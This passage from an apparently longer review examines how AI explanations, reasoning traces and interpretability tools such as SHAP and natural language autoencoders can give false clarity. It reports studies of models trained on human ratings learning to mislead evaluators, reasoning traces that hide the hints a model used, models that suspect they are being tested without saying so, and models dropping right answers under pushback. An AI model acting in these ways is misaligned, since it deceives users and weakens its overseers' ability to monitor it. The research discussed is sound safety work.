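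Participants also accepted answers more often when they found the reasoning trace helpful (86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not), but their judgments were right less often (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Nguyen would expect this, but participants said whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

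*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured felt understanding more directly. In the study, a language model wrote explanations of charts that show what influenced an AI system's output. These explanations raised people's perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their perceived trust by 0.26. The researchers found that the explanations increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. Nguyen similarly describes how feeling that we understand something leads us to accept it. This is a problem only if the feeling is mistaken, since people who do understand a system better may have good reason to trust it more.

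### What helped people reject wrong answers

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers compare this method to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. In Nguyen's terms, the arguments against make the answer feel less clear, which gives the reader a reason to keep thinking.

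The method has a cost, because people also accepted fewer right answers than they did with a one-sided explanation (67.7% compared with 74.0%). Which method is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a share p of its answers is right and people accept answers at the rates in the first table. Arguments for and against then lead to more correct judgments only if:

(1 − p) × 11.1 > p × 6.3

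This holds when p is below about 0.64. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and about 67% with arguments for and against. The two-sided method would still be worth using if accepting a wrong answer did at least eleven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These numbers are rough, and people would probably accept more answers from a system they knew to be reliable. Still, a method that worked well when the AI was wrong half the time may not work as well when the AI is usually right.

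The arguments against an answer can also be empty. R1 solved one integral correctly, and V3 argued against the solution by listing mistakes somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A manipulator could deliberately include only weak objections, which would work much like the evidential preemption Begby describes.

Sources look more promising. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation as well brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%. The experiment also used real and relevant sources, which chatbots do not always provide.

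People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If the effect is real, people would find it harder to spot the errors of a model that became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

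### Does training on human ratings favour clarity?

Developers often train language models by having people score or compare responses, then adjusting the model to produce responses that people rate more highly. When raters cannot easily check the answers, they may favor the one that feels clearest.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this kind of training on question answering and programming. When the reward measured correctness imperfectly, the model learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct, it got more answers right, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure.

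This resembles what Nguyen's mother told him about fast food. A model rewarded for approval can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. When the reward depends only on correctness, accuracy may improve while the model grows no more convincing. The experiment does not show that truth and clarity conflict, because the reward for correctness ignored the explanations. Developers could try to reward both correctness and clarity.

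Several newer papers suggest that training still has this effect, but they do not test it. Palod and colleagues speculate that one-sided explanations persuade people because developers have optimised models to satisfy users. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He says that training favours the lovely ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses. If these suggestions are right, then on Eaton's account of function, satisfying users could become part of what these explanations are for, even if nobody intended to seduce them.

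Using AI models as raters would not necessarily solve the problem. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave up their answers more often when a user's rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They held on to right answers more often than wrong ones, but a casually confident rebuttal still led DeepSeek-V3 to abandon 69.5% of its right answers and 97.2% of its wrong ones. The models in this study were arguing with a user rather than rating responses for training, but a model easily swayed by longer arguments might well reward them as a rater too.

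## Can tools that explain an AI model mislead the people who use them?

Researchers build interpretability tools to show how an AI model works or why it gave an output. These tools can mislead even professionals, and some of the newest give explanations in fluent English that are often wrong in their details. Users can catch some errors by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Claims about what a model believes or intends are much harder to check.

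### Charts and numbers

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two such tools. One, called SHAP, divides a model's prediction among the features that went into it, such as a person's age and education. The other builds a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so users can see each effect on a chart. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used the tools to examine a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The charts sometimes helped them find missing values, but participants also misread the charts, and some could not describe what the charts showed. The tools made participants more willing to deploy the model even when they felt something was wrong, and even when the researchers had manipulated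 the charts to show nonsense.

A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Kaur was surprised to see people make up stories to justify oddities in the data. This resembles what Nguyen calls cognitive facility, since someone who can easily explain an oddity has no reason to investigate it. However, many participants were happy to base decisions on the charts while admitting they did not understand the maths. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust computers, explains this better than a feeling of understanding does. Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied that feeling more directly and found that users felt they understood a model better than they did.

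Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe people who trusted an explanation they knew they could not understand. Participants watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the least understandable but more intelligent, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later. Participants without that background took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. Porter's view that numbers impress people by seeming scientific fits this better than Nguyen's account. Being suspicious of whatever feels too clear would not have helped these participants, because the numbers did not feel clear.

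An explanation can also be easy to read without reflecting anything the model has learned. Researchers can check for this by replacing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, which removes everything the model learned. If a tool gives the same explanation for the randomised model as for the trained one, the explanation cannot be about what the trained model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites work from 2018 in which Adebayo and colleagues used this test to rule out explanation methods.

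### Translating a model's activity into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that explains a language model's internal state in words rather than charts. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode that state. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model to translate an activation into English and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation closely.

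The researchers measure success with this score:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The double bars with the 2 stand for squared distance, and E stands for the average over many activations. A system that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was about 20% to 40% of the error from always outputting the average.

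A description can score well without being readable or true. The fluent English comes from two other parts of the training. In a "warm start", the verbaliser first learns to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to guess what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from departing from that style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score rose. Readers who trust a description because it reads well are therefore relying on a style that the verbaliser learned from Claude's guesses.

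The descriptions do contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge things such as a blogger's age or the period a book dates from. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

But the descriptions also contain many false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about other details, according to figures in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes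 and give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score measures the wrong thing. They imagine a description with two parts: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. A human reader wants to know the second part, but it improves the score only if it moves the reconstruction closer to the original. A false account of the activation's purpose could score just as well. They compare this to a witness describing a suspect well enough for the police to find him, without establishing what he did.

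An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports part of this argument. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. One had an ordinary warm start, while the other learned from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Claude then judged whether the autoencoders' claims about the text were true.

| Warm start | Score before main training | Score after | True claims before | True claims after |
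|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, although one made about eleven times as many true claims. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may have been enough to identify the activation. The main training does remove some bad material. When the researchers added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. But that sentence was irrelevant and useless for reconstruction, and the training can leave in a falsehood that helps the reconstructor.

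Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some pressure towards truth, since deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false but related claims also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, as would be expected if the score rewards claims for being related rather than true. The claims were all about the text, so the result is little evidence of whether the score favours true claims about the model's thinking.

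Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between competing descriptions of an activation. It selected the verbaliser's description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time across 35 comparisons, which could easily be chance (the standard error was 6.7 points). The reconstructor also had the real activation to compare against, which a human reader would not. However, the result is harder to interpret because Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's descriptions as true, and some of them probably already contained errors.

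Developers can reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final stage of training, with a language model as the judge, and the descriptions became more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method also works only for claims the judge can check against the text.

### Testing an explanation by changing the model

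A stronger test is to change the part of the model that an explanation refers to. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The study's analysis suggested that the model first represented "Texas" and then used it to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

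The explanation passed a test it could have failed, which shows that the feature affects the answer as the explanation predicts. The test does not show that this is the model's only route to the answer, or that the model handles other questions the same way. The features belonged to a second, more readable network that researchers had trained to imitate the original model. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original, so the test did not depend entirely on the imitation.

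Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on their own tool. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results, Δ, to change the model's activation h:

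h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked the model for an odd number, but the model's instructions said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions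 rather than a belief. The researchers also report that the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and that they apparently could not reproduce the experiment with the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

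Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most need them. One important use of the tool is to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of suspicion in tests than in ordinary use, and generally fewer when they made the tests more realistic. Something in the model therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, but the difference might be a response to artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief that it is being tested. The finding is still useful, because if a model can tell tests from ordinary use in any way, developers have reason to worry that it will behave differently in the two.

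### Are reasoning traces faithful?

Many users rely on a simpler source, the model's own account of its reasoning. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when someone asks a model to explain an earlier answer, it generates more text without access to a record of how it produced that answer. He mentions a New York lawyer who tried to check ChatGPT's legal citations by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real. The answer was yes, but ChatGPT had made them up. Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves may be too strong, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes report concepts researchers have inserted into their activations.

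A reasoning trace has a better chance of being faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. But traces can leave out important influences and may not determine the answer. Šekrst and Geld summarise two kinds of experiment. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put misleading hints in the prompt, and models followed the hints without mentioning them. The unchanged answers are weaker evidence than the unmentioned hints, because a model might normally use its trace and reach the same answer another way only when the trace is damaged.

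Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar problems in Opus 4.6. It sometimes gave a wrong answer, such as 48, after its written calculations had repeatedly reached the right one, 24. On 10 of 16 evaluations, their tool also detected signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this suspicion in writing.

The written reasoning can also reveal things that the tool misses. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model expressed suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, partly because the researchers examined only fifty words or word fragments in each long response. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. So it makes sense to take worrying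 statements in the written reasoning seriously, though their absence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### When simplification helps

An explanation does not have to be completely accurate to be useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends tools such as LIME on these grounds. LIME makes small changes to a model's input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple equation to the results. Critics object that the equation works differently from the model and sometimes makes different predictions, so it gives people only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher agrees that the equation differs in both ways but argues that people can still gain real understanding from it, because scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, yet it helps people understand how pressure, volume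 and temperature are related.

Fleisher calls such useful falsehoods idealisations and says they tend to have three benefits: they make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make no important difference, and focus attention on the pattern someone wants to understand. For instance, LIME can grey out everything in a photo except the cat's face to show that the rest made little difference to the label "cat".

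Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by squaring their income in tens of thousands of dollars, so someone who earns $30,000 scores 9. Near that income, the line 6 × income − 9 closely approximates the score. At $31,000 the line gives 9.6 and the true score is 9.61, but at $60,000 it gives 27 and the true score is 36. The line would help an applicant who wants to know how a small raise would affect their score, but mislead one who expects to double their income.

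A simplification becomes false clarity when it gets something wrong that matters to the user's question and the user has no way of noticing. The ideal gas law is a simplification, but scientists know roughly when it stops working. Some of the data scientists in Kaur's study could not say what their charts showed, so a chart that helped an expert could have given them false clarity. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant might stay in a bad job because of this error. They also point out that SHAP can pick out different features as important when run twice on the same decision. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can explain the same decision differently, and says that well-supported explanations may be rare at present.

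Natural language autoencoders pose a particular risk of misleading people, because their false details look just like their true ones. Šekrst and Geld propose separating claims about what an activation does from the words that identify it, and marking those claims as hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the model.
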